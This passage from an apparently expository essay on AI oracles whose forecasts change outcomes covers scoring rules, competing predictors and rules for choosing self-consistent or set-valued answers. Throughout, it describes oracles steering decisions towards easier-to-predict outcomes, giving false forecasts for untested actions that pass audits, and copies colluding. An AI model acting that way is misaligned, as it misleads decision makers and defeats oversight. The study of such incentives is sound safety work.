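Boeken and colleagues prove a theorem about when this works. A causal diagram guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists, however its variables influence one another along the arrows, if and only if the action separates the report from the outcome. Separation here means that knowing the action blocks every path between the report and the outcome in the diagram. For a report, an action and an outcome, this amounts to saying that the report can affect the outcome only through the action, and that the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause.

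The launch breaks the first condition if the report also affects morale. Suppose the action is whether investors fund the launch, but engineers also read the forecast and work better when it is high. If the oracle reports p as the chance that a funded launch succeeds, the true chance might be 0.6 + 0.1p. The question is circular again. Its self-consistent answer is about 0.67, but an oracle that minimised its Brier penalty would report about 0.69. Conditioning on funding reduces the slope from 0.25 to 0.1, which weakens the circularity without removing it.

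The second condition is easier to overlook. Suppose investors fund a launch if its forecast is at least 0.75 or if they have good news of their own, which they do half the time. A funded launch succeeds with probability 0.8 when the news is good and 0.6 when it isn't. After a forecast of at least 0.75, investors fund every launch, and 70% succeed. After a lower forecast, they fund only the launches they have good news about, and 80% of those succeed. So no forecast for a funded launch is correct, even though the forecast affects only the funding. The company could instead ask how likely the launch would be to succeed if someone made the investors fund it regardless of their news. That question has a definite answer, 0.7, but the answer would look wrong in the company's records, because 80% of funded launches would succeed after a forecast of 0.7.

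The theorem is about what a diagram guarantees. If separation fails, some possible reaction has no correct forecast, but a particular reaction may still have one. For example, the original launch had the correct answer 0.6 without any conditioning.

One can try to restore separation by also conditioning on people's responses, such as whether investors fund the launch and whether the engineers stay. But if twenty people each make one yes-or-no decision, the oracle has to give about a million forecasts, one for each combination of decisions. Conditioning on a summary, such as the total investment, requires fewer forecasts, but the report can still influence whatever the summary omits.

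People may also fail to list an action because they haven't thought of it as a separate choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what he would order. The oracle could lead him to order something cheap by predicting that he won't enjoy the meal, so the forecast would influence the meal it was about.

### Only one forecast gets tested

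Even if the separation holds and the list is complete, an oracle scored for accuracy has a new way to steer people, because they take only one of the actions and the oracle's score depends only on the forecast for that action.

*Joint Scoring Rules* uses an intensive care unit to illustrate the problem. The unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is correct, because a forecast above 70% lowers the chance of death to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is exactly 70%, which is 20 points below the resulting chance of death.

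The hospital therefore asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and picks the option with the lower chance of death. If the oracle is honest, patients get extra care, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead reports a 90% chance of death without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The penalty is lower because death without extra care is easier to predict than survival with it.

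An audit would find nothing wrong, because the oracle predicted that 90% of patients without extra care would die, and 90% did. Boeken and colleagues call such a set of forecasts observationally correct, meaning correct for every action that people might take after reading it. The false forecast is about an action that nobody takes, so no outcome can contradict it.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no ordinary scoring rule can fix this. In their example, one action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the decision maker takes whichever action the oracle gives the higher probability. An oracle that reports both honestly has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If it reports 0.2 for the better action, the decision maker takes the worse one, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

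A symmetric scoring rule treats good and bad outcomes alike, so honest forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 have the same expected score. If the rule is also strictly proper, both have a better expected score than an honest forecast of 0.5. An honest oracle therefore expects a better score if the decision maker takes an action with a 25% chance of success than one with a 50% chance, but the decision maker prefers the action with the 50% chance. With one predictor and a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric rule can ensure both that the decision maker takes the best action and that the oracle's forecast for it is honest.

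### When even the tested forecast is false

In those examples, the oracle was honest about the action people took, but Boeken and colleagues show that it can also gain by misreporting that action's chance. Suppose the two actions still have chances 0.5 and 0.25, but people take the second only if its forecast is at least 0.4 and the forecast for the first is at most 0.4. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and a penalty of 0.25. If the oracle reports 0.4 for both, people take the second action, and the penalty is 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.21. The oracle lowers its penalty even though its forecast for the action that gets tested is off by 15 percentage points.

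Their impossibility theorem extends this to almost any scoring rule. It applies whenever a false forecast about an easy case can score better than a true forecast about a hard one. Under some way of choosing actions, the oracle then scores better by lying about the forecast that gets tested, even though its report can affect the outcome only through the action.

The decision process in the example is odd, since people take the second action only after hearing something false about it. A hospital with a written rule can make sure it doesn't decide this way. The theorem is more worrying for crowds, because whoever designs the score doesn't know how they decide.

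### Paying for good outcomes

One option is to give up symmetry and reward the oracle for good outcomes as well as accuracy. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The decision maker follows the recommendation, and the expert's reward depends on the prediction and the actual outcome.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a simple rule of this kind gives one point if the patient survives and subtracts the Brier penalty. If survival has probability q, an honest forecast scores q² on average, and misreporting by d lowers that average by d². An honest forecast therefore scores 0.64 on average if the patient gets extra care and 0.01 if not, so the oracle's best strategy is to get the patient treated and forecast the result honestly.

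With more complicated outcomes, such as survival with a severe disability, the hospital has to put a number on each one. Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the oracle with that number plus an accuracy bonus. The bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference between any two actions. If the designers overestimate that difference and set the bonus too high, the oracle may again favour a worse action that is easier to predict.

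*Joint Scoring Rules* objects that people find it very hard to specify what they value. One reply is that they can rate the outcome after seeing it instead of writing their values down in advance. They can also ask for forecasts about every action and choose one themselves, knowing what to expect from it. But an outcome might change people's values or their ability to report them, and an oracle rewarded for high ratings would gain from a change that made people easier to please.

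A reward for success also makes the oracle exaggerate far more if its report can affect the outcome other than through the action. Suppose the company applies the same rule to the original launch, where the chance of success is 0.45 + 0.25p. The oracle's best report is then 0.9, although only 67.5% of launches succeed. Under the plain Brier score, its best report was 0.65. This remedy therefore depends heavily on the report affecting the outcome only through the action.

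### Taking every action some of the time

Another approach is to sometimes take an action other than the one that looks best. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) compare the problem to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked than others, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones worth more when they are marked.

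For the oracle, the rule is to divide the score by the probability of the action that people took:

score = s(forecast for a, outcome) / r(a)

Here s is any strictly proper scoring rule, a is the action people take, and r(a) is the probability that they take it. If an action has a 1% chance, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 100 when people take it, so the two factors cancel on average. The oracle's expected score is therefore the same as if people had taken every action and scored every forecast.

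Suppose the hospital follows the better-looking forecast 99% of the time and does the opposite 1% of the time. With the weights, honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 whatever the hospital decides. Falsely reporting 95% for patients with extra care raises this to about 0.81. Without the weights, the oracle would still do better by lying, because its expected penalty would be about 0.10 rather than about 0.16 for honest forecasts.

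Chen and colleagues prove that a score can make honesty strictly best, whatever action people settle on, only if every action has some chance of being taken. An oracle has no incentive to predict accurately what would follow an action that people will certainly avoid. The hospital would therefore have to withhold care occasionally, even when it believes the care will save lives. Of 10,000 patients, 100 would go without care, and about 90 of them would die, instead of 20 if they had received it.

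The hospital can read the forecasts before it chooses the probabilities, as long as they are all above zero and it uses them in the score. But the oracle must expect the hospital to do this, and a promise to take a terrible action now and then is hard to believe. If the oracle doesn't believe it, it can give a false forecast for that action without expecting a lower score.

Making the chance tiny reduces the harm but makes the scores erratic. If a patient survives without extra care after a forecast of 90% death, the ordinary penalty is 0.81, and dividing it by a 1% chance gives a weighted penalty of 81. *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that as the probabilities shrink, the amount of data needed for training grows without limit. The hospital also has to know its own probabilities exactly. Boeken and colleagues found in simulations that estimating them from the records biases the scores in small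 samples.

The method is more attractive when no option is terrible. A company could easily toss a weighted coin to choose between two advertising campaigns, for example. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated learning agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. Strictly proper decision scores let the agents learn to solve the problem together.

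Random choices also help an oracle that learns from the results. If the hospital retrained a single forecast on its latest outcomes, the forecast would keep crossing the 70% threshold. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts behave much better if the report affects the outcome only through the action and every action keeps some probability of being chosen. With enough data, one round of training gives forecasts of 90% without extra care and 20% with it, wherever the forecasts started, and further rounds don't change these numbers.

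### Removing the reward for predictability

For the launch in two cities, multiplying the two errors removed the uncertainty part of the penalty, and with it the gain from steering. Boeken and colleagues extend this to conditional forecasts and any larger number of outcomes. For an action with n outcomes, of which a share m were deaths, the penalty for a forecast p is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

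The first term compares the forecast with the observed share. The second corrects for random variation, since even a perfect forecast will rarely match that share exactly. With n = 2, the formula is the product of the two errors. The penalty for a single batch can be negative, but on average it equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability.

In the intensive care unit example, an honest oracle's expected penalty is now zero whichever option the hospital chooses, so the oracle gains nothing from predictable deaths. In the example where the oracle reported 0.4 for both actions, the penalty is now 0.0225 for that lie and zero for an honest report.

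However, the oracle also loses nothing by calling extra care useless, because the hospital then withholds the care and never tests the claim. The score leaves the oracle indifferent between this lie and the truth, so even a slight preference for one treatment could still sway its answer. If the hospital gives every option some chance of being chosen, honesty becomes strictly best, and this time the hospital doesn't need to know the probabilities. But it does need at least two patients for every option, with independent outcomes.

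### Two oracles scored against each other

A second oracle can do the work of the second outcome. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals on the action people took. With two predictors and the Brier penalty, the first one's expected score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts and q is the true chance. The uncertainty q(1 − q) has dropped out, because it hurts both predictors equally. If both are honest, each expects zero whether or not the patient gets extra care. A predictor that steers the hospital towards an easier case helps its rival exactly as much as itself.

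Removing the gain from steering isn't enough, because both predictors might give the same false forecast and score zero. The hospital prevents this by taking the most favourable forecast for each option and choosing the option that looks best. Suppose both predictors forecast that 95% of patients will die with extra care. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care, and that predictor gains 0.75², or about 0.56, from its rival.

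The opposite lie fails as well. Suppose both predictors report that only 10% will die without extra care, so the hospital withholds it. If one switches to the honest 90%, the hospital still acts on the other's 10%, and the predictor that switched gains 0.64.

The theorem covers two or more predictors who all know the true probabilities. Whenever no predictor can gain by changing its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action and every predictor is honest about that action. Predictors gain nothing by lying about the other actions, and a large enough lie lets a rival profit. A second theorem shows that among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

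People may find it hard to ignore the less favourable forecasts. With two predictors, they can average the forecasts if their preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, a single honest predictor may not be able to move the average far enough. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that averaging still works if groups of predictors can change their forecasts together, because all the others can then gain from exposing a lie.

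People who also want honest forecasts about actions they don't take can choose actions at random, as Chen and colleagues suggest. With several predictors, they can limit the random choice to actions they would accept if they knew the truth. Alternatively, they can always test an action on which the predictors disagree. This rule makes honesty strictly best for every action, but it is fragile because predictors with slightly different errors disagree about everything, which makes the choice almost random.

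Zero-sum scoring also makes long lists of actions manageable. People can split the list in half, ask for forecasts about each half, keep the better one, and repeat, so a thousand actions take ten comparisons. Or they can ask another predictor which action they will choose, then compare that action with all the others as a group. The diner can therefore list every meal instead of every restaurant.

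### The experiment and the assumption of equal information

*Joint Scoring Rules* tests the idea on small simulated decisions with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network sets the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences reads the forecasts and favours the actions that look best. The training deliberately rewards steering by including the forecast's effect on the decision in the gradient.

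Without any remedy, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The errors were self-reinforcing, because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained from making sure nobody took that action. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision maker did better.

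A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Cutting the gradient through the decision reduced the steering, and so did training a model against a frozen copy of itself. Training two slightly different versions of the model against each other reduced it faster and by more. The results hardly changed when the experiment used the Brier score, more than two predictors, or averaged forecasts.

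This is good evidence that the method can work when designers control the training, but weaker evidence for the theorem itself. The simulated decision maker chose partly at random, so many actions had some chance of being tested, which by itself helps honesty. A hospital that always chose the best-looking option would not have this benefit.

The assumption that all predictors know the same things matters a great deal. An example from Chen and colleagues shows why, though they use it to criticise an early design for decision markets. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3.

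If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If he instead claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar. The expected Brier penalty of his solar forecast is then 1/9 lower than the market's, but the company's chance of profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3. An expert who knows that others are wrong about an action can earn from that knowledge only if the company takes the action.

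Two oracles scored against each other would have the same problem. If one believed the market's figures and the other knew solar's true chance, the company would act on the more favourable forecast of 2/3 and choose solar. The better-informed oracle would gain 1/9 without lying, and the company would still choose wrongly. The theorem rules this out by assuming that both oracles know solar's true chance.

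Using two copies of one oracle makes their information nearly equal, but it can also remove their reason to be honest. If each copy expects the other to give the same report as it does, it expects a score of zero for any forecast, true or false. Gradient training against a frozen copy avoids this because the gradient is calculated with the other copy's forecast held fixed. However, an oracle that searches for high-scoring reports after training might not treat that forecast as fixed. Copies that share some goal outside the game could also pursue it together without lowering their combined score, which is always zero.

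### What the remedies would cost a hospital

| Method | What the hospital has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for good outcomes | Put a value on each outcome, before or after it happens | Strong reason to exaggerate if the report has another route to the outcome |
| Randomise and weight the scores | Sometimes withhold care, with known probabilities | Deaths, and scores dominated by rare cases |
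| Remove uncertainty from the score | Collect at least two independent outcomes for each option that it uses | No reason for honesty about options it never uses |
| Score two oracles against each other | Run two oracles with equal information | A better-informed oracle can profit from a bad choice, and copies may not compete |

A hospital with thousands of similar patients could remove the uncertainty from the score and randomise only when doctors don't know which treatment is better. That would have little downside, but it wouldn't protect against a lie that made a life-saving treatment look useless, because doctors would no longer think the choice was close.

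A company with one launch can't collect repeated outcomes, so competing oracles seem more practical. The company could give both oracles the same documents to keep their information close to equal. The oracles would help it choose its own budget or launch date. They would help less with a forecast that thousands of investors read, because the company can't list all the ways investors might respond, and the forecasts would again influence the outcome in ways that the conditions leave out.

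## If several answers are self-consistent, which one should be given?

When thousands of investors read a forecast, the company needs a number that stays true once they have read it, and there may be more than one. In the startup example from Heitzig, a founder asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. With no answer, the chance is 0.4. After a report of p, it is

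f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)

The part after the first minus sign is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so all three are self-consistent. The oracle would be accurate whether it forecast a 10% or a 90% chance, so whoever chooses between those forecasts largely decides whether the startup survives.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes the same point about stock prices, which could rise or fall because a highly trusted oracle forecast that they would. A smaller, real example is a prediction market on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner, since a high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw.

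Ideally, the oracle would pick the forecast that is better for people, but somebody would then have to define "better" and train the oracle to aim for it. People proposed oracles partly to avoid this problem of giving a powerful AI the right goal.

The essay also gives a reason for some optimism. A forecast comes true only if people go along with it, and they usually won't do something the forecast says will end badly for them. This should rule out many terrible self-consistent answers, but not a market crash, because selling is sensible for each investor who expects the others to sell.

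### Four rules for picking one number

The table applies several rules to the startup. Each gives a self-consistent answer.

| Rule | Report |
|---|---|
| Best expected Brier score among self-consistent answers | 0.1 or 0.9, which tie |
| Repeated asking, starting from 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Repeated asking, starting from 1 | 0.9 |
| Most uncertain forecast | 0.8 |
| Lowest predicted harm | 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which harms count |

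An oracle left to choose may give the answer it expects to be most accurate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers two self-consistent forecasts, one giving event A an 80% chance and the other 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score chooses 80%, because the outcome is then easier to predict. Its expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.16 at 80% and 0.21 at 30%. An oracle that only reports its true estimate could give either forecast, so something else has to determine which one it gives.

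For the startup, choosing the self-consistent answer with the best expected score still leaves a tie. The expected penalty is 0.09 for a report of 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8. Dropping the requirement of self-consistency also leaves a tie, because a report of 0 leaves a 5% chance of success, a report of 1 leaves a 95% chance, and both have an expected penalty of 0.05. A very slight preference could therefore determine whether the startup is likely to succeed. For example, an oracle that cared about its later scores might favour failure because it would get no more hard questions about a company that had closed. The essay calls this kind of tie-break dangerous but unlikely in an oracle that otherwise considers each question separately. According to the essay, such an oracle would probably give either the first self-consistent answer it finds or the one with the best expected score.

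Repeated asking feeds each hypothetical answer back in as the next report, so the oracle's preferences no longer determine which answer is given. Starting from 0.4, the startup's numbers are 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and so on down to 0.1. Any start below 0.8 leads to 0.1, and any start above it leads to 0.9. The procedure settles on 0.8 only if it starts there, because the slope at that point is above 1, as it was at 0.6 in the bank run.

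As with retraining, the starting point then decides the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that an oracle which searches this way could still be safer than one that optimises outcomes, if it has only one self-consistent answer and that answer is safe, or if a randomly chosen self-consistent answer would probably be safe. With a starting value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the startup would get 0.1 four times out of five. An engineer who set the starting value to 0.5 because it looked neutral would always get 0.1.

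One could also stop after a single step. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that the oracle imagine a world where a simpler forecaster with fixed numbers takes its place. The oracle then predicts what would happen if people read the simpler forecast. If that forecast is 0.4, the oracle reports 0.31. This gives a unique answer without any search, but the answer isn't self-consistent, because the chance becomes 0.23 once people read 0.31. Somebody also has to choose the simpler forecaster.

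Fornasiere and colleagues propose, in a footnote, choosing the prediction that "commits the least about the future". They present this as a way to choose without considering consequences, but give no formula. One natural reading is the forecast with the highest entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event this is the forecast nearest 0.5, so the oracle would give the startup 0.8. That answer is true if people hear it once. But if the oracle updates its forecast every week and an early forecast is slightly too low, later forecasts will drift towards 0.1.

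Another reading selects 0.1, the answer nearest the baseline of 0.4. The two readings lead to chances of success that differ by 70 percentage points. Entropy also depends on how finely the question divides the outcomes. If the forecast distinguishes ten equally likely sizes of success, the highest-entropy answer is the one that gives success a total chance of 0.9. Whoever words the question can therefore change the result, even if the rule is applied without regard to consequences.

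### Choosing by predicted harm

Bengio and colleagues have the Scaffold, rather than the trained network, choose among self-consistent numbers, using explicit criteria that people can audit. Acceptable criteria in the paper include the training loss, calibration on the fixed data, how closely a number satisfies the consistency equation, fixed sets of evaluation questions, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. For instance, the Scaffold may prefer the number with the lower predicted chance of a harmful event specified by the designers.

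Of these criteria, only predicted harm can distinguish 0.1 from 0.9. The training loss, calibration and evaluation results describe the Predictor, which is the same whichever number the Scaffold releases, and both numbers satisfy the consistency equation exactly.

Suppose the designers define the harmful event as a serious injury from one of the company's products, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the startup succeeds and no chance if it fails. The chance of injury is then 1 in 10,000 after a report of 0.1 and 9 in 10,000 after a report of 0.9, so the Scaffold releases 0.1. If they instead define it as an employee losing their home, which can happen only if the startup fails, the Scaffold releases 0.9. The designers may have written either definition without thinking about startups.

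Choosing an answer by predicted harm brings back value judgements. Bengio and colleagues say that the choice of harmful event is normative and that people should make it. They concede that a definition of the harmful event good enough to withstand optimisation "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". But they argue that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

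That reply is more convincing for a veto than for a tie-break. With no answer, the chance of injury is 4 in 10,000. A guardrail that allowed the odds to triple would let the Scaffold release either number, so an imperfect definition of harm would make no difference here. But a tie-break acts on any difference, however small. It also ignores benefits, so in a case like this it selects the answer that leads to less happening.

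The judgement is still much more limited than an agent's. The Scaffold chooses among a few numbers that would each be accurate, using a written rule that outsiders can inspect, and it can't invent new ways of reducing harm. This limit weakens as the number of candidates grows. If the oracle forecasts ten such startups together, and each responds only to its own forecast, there are 59,049 self-consistent lists, and picking the one with the lowest predicted harm means choosing among that many futures.

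Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, since it leaves the startup with a chance of 0.4. The guardrail treats withholding an answer as the cautious option, but Bengio and colleagues say that cases where doing so is risky need separate analysis.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a credal set, which is a set of probabilities, instead of a single number. People will still react to the answer, but a rule written in advance is meant to determine the set completely, so that neither the oracle nor the code around it can choose what to report.

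The reaction function now needs a value for every set that the oracle might report. In the startup example, if a set C runs from a lowest to a highest value with midpoint m and width w, the chance of success becomes

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

The founder responds to the middle of the range, but a wider range moves the chance closer to 0.4. For example, the chance is about 0.41 after she hears "10% to 90%".

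An obvious requirement is that the reported set C should contain the resulting chance, or f(C) ∈ C. Heitzig finds this too weak, partly because there may be no smallest set that meets it. For example, {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it but have no value in common, so the oracle would still have to choose between them, which was the original problem. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 also always meets the requirement, but it gives the founder no information.

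The requirement also doesn't account for how people use a set. If the oracle reports a range of 40% to 85%, the chance becomes about 53%, which is inside the range. But the range also allows a cautious founder to plan around its lowest figure, 40%. If everyone does this, the chance becomes 31%, which is outside the range, so the oracle's answer is false.

Heitzig's stronger condition covers every such reading. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

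C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The right-hand side is the set of all results that would occur if people treated some subset C′ of the answer C as the whole answer. Every result has to be in C, so the answer stays true however people narrow it. Every value in C also has to be one of the results, which excludes values that no subset would bring about.

In the launch example, suppose the chance after the oracle reports a range always lies between the chances after it reports the individual values in that range. The full range from 0 to 1 then fails, because its readings lead only to chances from 0.45 to 0.70. Reporting 0.45 to 0.70 also fails, because its readings lead to chances from 0.5625 to 0.625, or to 0.5 if people ignore the report.

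The empty set, which represents declining to answer, is a subset of every answer, and the reaction to it is the baseline. The baseline therefore belongs to every strongly self-consistent set, so the answer is never empty.

### Why a smallest set exists

Let F(C) be the set of reactions to all the subsets of C. Adding elements to C keeps all its existing subsets, so it can add reactions to F(C) but can't remove any. Knaster and Tarski proved that for operators with this property, there is a smallest set with F(C) = C.

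To prove this, we call a set sealed if none of its readings leads outside it. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. Let M be the set of values that belong to every sealed set.

- Any subset of M is also a subset of every sealed set, so the reaction to it belongs to every sealed set, and hence to M. M is therefore sealed, which means that F(M) lies inside M.
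- Since F(M) lies inside M, applying F again gives a set inside F(M). So F(M) is sealed too.
- M lies inside every sealed set, including F(M). M and F(M) each contain the other, so they are equal.

Any other solution is also sealed and so contains M, which makes M the smallest. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report this set.

The argument orders sets by inclusion and puts no condition on the reaction function, which may fall or jump. In the flood barrier example, without a forecast the barrier stays open and a flood is certain, so the set has to contain 1. If the report is 1, the city closes the barrier and prevents the flood, so the set also has to contain 0. Whatever the city does on hearing {0, 1}, the chance will be 0 or 1, so {0, 1} is the answer, even though no single number was self-consistent. From this set the city learns that a flood is either certain or impossible, but not which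 action leads to which.

One can find the smallest set by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. For the startup, the first step gives {0.4}. The second adds 0.31, the reaction to 0.4. The third adds 0.23, the reaction to 0.31 alone, and 0.27, the reaction to 0.31 and 0.4 together.

The process may never finish, and even the infinite set it produces may leave out the chance that results when people hear that set. Suppose the investors in the launch example respond only to the highest figure in a set. The steps then collect 0.5, 0.575, 0.594, 0.598 and so on, approaching 0.6 but never reaching it. If the investors heard this whole infinite set, they would respond to its limit of 0.6, and the chance would be 0.6, which isn't in the set.

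Heitzig repairs this by allowing only closed sets, which contain every limit their members approach. The operator now adds any missing limits, and the same proof shows that a smallest solution exists. If similar sets always produce similar reactions, the infinite sequence together with its limits is that solution. Otherwise the calculation may have to continue from there. This change loosens the condition slightly, because the answer may include values that readings approach but never reach.

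### An interval for the launch

The repaired answer in that version of the launch is an endless list: 0.5, 0.575, 0.594 and so on, plus 0.6. Nobody would want to publish such a list, so Heitzig also considers a version in which the answer must be an interval, with any gaps filled in.

The smallest self-consistent interval has a simple formula if two conditions hold. First, the reaction to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as the reported number rises. Second, the reaction to a range must stay within the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it, which Heitzig calls the no-overshoot condition. The interval then runs from the baseline to the number that repeated asking reaches, starting from the baseline.

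For the launch, repeated asking starts at the baseline of 0.5 and leads to 0.6. The reaction function is a rising straight line, so if investors meet the no-overshoot condition, the oracle reports [0.5, 0.6].

The interval runs from 0.5, the baseline chance if nobody hears a forecast, to 0.6, the forecast that stays true once announced. If the forecast had no influence, the interval would shrink to a single number. The interval is wider than a reader needs, because anyone who acts on some part of it brings about a chance between 0.575 and 0.6. The lower three-quarters of the range are included only because the answer must contain the baseline and can't have gaps.

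The formula can fail when a higher forecast makes the event less likely. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam is 0.8 without a forecast and 0.9 − 0.5p after a report of p. The self-consistent number is 0.6, so the formula would give [0.6, 0.8]. But drivers who read 0.8 would reduce the chance to 0.5, which is outside that interval. The smallest self-consistent interval is [0.5, 0.8]. A smallest interval always exists, but outside the theorem's conditions it must be calculated from the reactions to whole ranges.

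### Two answers for the startup

Heitzig computed the startup's smallest set on a grid of values. It consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus sparsely scattered points up to 0.40. It contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the calculation starts from the baseline of 0.4 and stays below 0.8. Requiring the set to be an interval gives [0.10, 0.40]. This matches the theorem's formula, although the example violates the no-overshoot condition for forecasts close to 1.

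The method therefore excludes two self-consistent answers, although the oracle did not choose to exclude them. Heitzig defends this for the interval version by arguing that someone who honestly started from the baseline and kept asking would never reach 0.9.

An even-handed variant treats every self-consistent number alike. It gives the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all the self-consistent numbers. For the startup, this set is [0.10, 0.90]. The Scaffold has to find every self-consistent number before it can use this variant, but the halving search for a single event may find only one.

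The paper distinguishes three kinds of neutrality, and the smallest set has two of them. It leaves the system nothing to select, and it treats high and low probabilities alike, so asking about failure instead of success gives the mirror-image answer. Only the variant has the third kind, which is that it favors no self-consistent number over another. For the startup, though, the variant is so wide that it rules out little more than certain failure and certain success.

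### How much depends on the baseline

If the startup's baseline were 0.79, the smallest interval would be [0.10, 0.79]. At 0.81 it would be [0.81, 0.90]. A change of two percentage points turns a vague and mostly pessimistic answer into a narrow and confident one. The Predictor's estimate of the baseline could easily be wrong by that much. A Predictor with a hidden preference could also get the answer it prefers by slightly distorting that estimate, with little loss of average accuracy.

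Heitzig shows why the stable answer nearest the baseline shouldn't replace the one that repeated asking reaches. With a baseline of 0.7, the nearer of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.9, which suggests the range [0.7, 0.9]. But if people act on 0.7, the chance falls to 0.67, outside that range. Moving the baseline across 0.5, halfway between 0.1 and 0.9, would also switch the answer, although nothing in people's behaviour changes there.

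The designers also have to decide whether "no answer" means an unread answer or a refusal that investors can see. If a visible refusal lowered the launch's chance to 0.4, the interval would be [0.4, 0.6] instead of [0.5, 0.6].

### What the calculation needs

A general search has to consider every subset of the values it has collected at each step. The number of values can grow from 1 to 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next bound has nearly 20,000 digits. If reports have two decimal places, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sets but only 5,151 intervals. An interval search that rounds outwards to two decimal places widens the interval by at least 0.01 at each step, so it ends within about a hundred steps. When the theorem's conditions hold, it is enough to ask repeatedly using single numbers.

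For forecasts with several outcomes, Heitzig uses a finite family of many-sided shapes to approximate every convex answer, meaning one without dents or holes. A finer family makes the approximation as close as desired. The approximate answer always contains the exact one, so it is never more precise than the exact answer. The number of steps has a known limit, but each step still requires searching the reactions to possible sub-answers.

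Finding out how people react to ranges may be harder than the arithmetic. Most recorded forecasts give a single number, but the company would need to know how investors would react to thousands of possible ranges. Investors may dislike vagueness. Suppose each percentage point of width lowers the launch's chance of success by one point. After a report of 50% to 60%, the chance is then 48.75%, which is outside the range. Widening the range to include that figure makes investors more doubtful still, and the process stops only at 0% to 60%. If each point of width lowers the chance by half a point instead, the range of 50% to 60% needs no widening.

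Proper scoring rules don't extend easily to sets, but Heitzig's design avoids this difficulty. The trained network still returns a single probability for each hypothetical set, so developers can score that probability in the usual way against what happens, as long as no training signal passes back through the search for the set to report.

Heitzig suggests the smallest set as a tie-breaking rule for LawZero's Scaffold, but acknowledges that the Scaffold releases only one number. Even an interval needs two numbers, so Bengio and colleagues would have to change their definition of a released answer. A set might fit more easily inside the guardrail. If the estimated chance of harm ran from 0.2% to 3% and the limit were 1%, the Scaffold could refer the case to a person because the range includes values both below and above the limit.

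### Who makes the choice now?

Designers still have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, and between intervals and more general sets. Heitzig leaves open which version is best. The choice affects the startup's chance of success, which by the reaction formula for sets is about 0.22 after the smallest set, 0.41 after the even-handed one and 0.4 if the oracle says nothing. The smallest set was meant to commit the oracle to as little as possible, but it cuts the startup's chance almost in half compared with silence.

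Fixing the rule in advance therefore moves discretion to the designers, which seems an improvement. They choose once, in public, before they know which founders will ask, so they can't easily use the rule to favour a particular company. An oracle that picks an answer for each question could favour one every time. The designers can still foresee the rule's general tendencies. For example, when the theorem's conditions hold, the smallest interval never crosses to the other side of an unstable answer such as 0.8, so a company that would struggle without the oracle won't get an optimistic forecast that could have rescued it.

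Whoever summarises the answer also gets some of the choice. If the oracle reports [0.10, 0.90], the founder can tell her investors that its range includes 90%. If they act on that figure, the chance becomes 0.9, and strong self-consistency ensures that the oracle's answer is still correct. If it reports [0.10, 0.40], the highest figure she can quote is 40%, which would make the chance 0.31.

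## Is a self-consistent answer an honest one?

Suppose the oracle tells a founder that her startup has a 10% chance of success. After her investors read the forecast and react, the chance is 10%. The founder later learns that a forecast of 90% would have been just as accurate. The oracle told her nothing false, but she may still feel deceived. Whether she is right to feel that way depends on what honesty requires of a forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome.

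### Three standards of honesty

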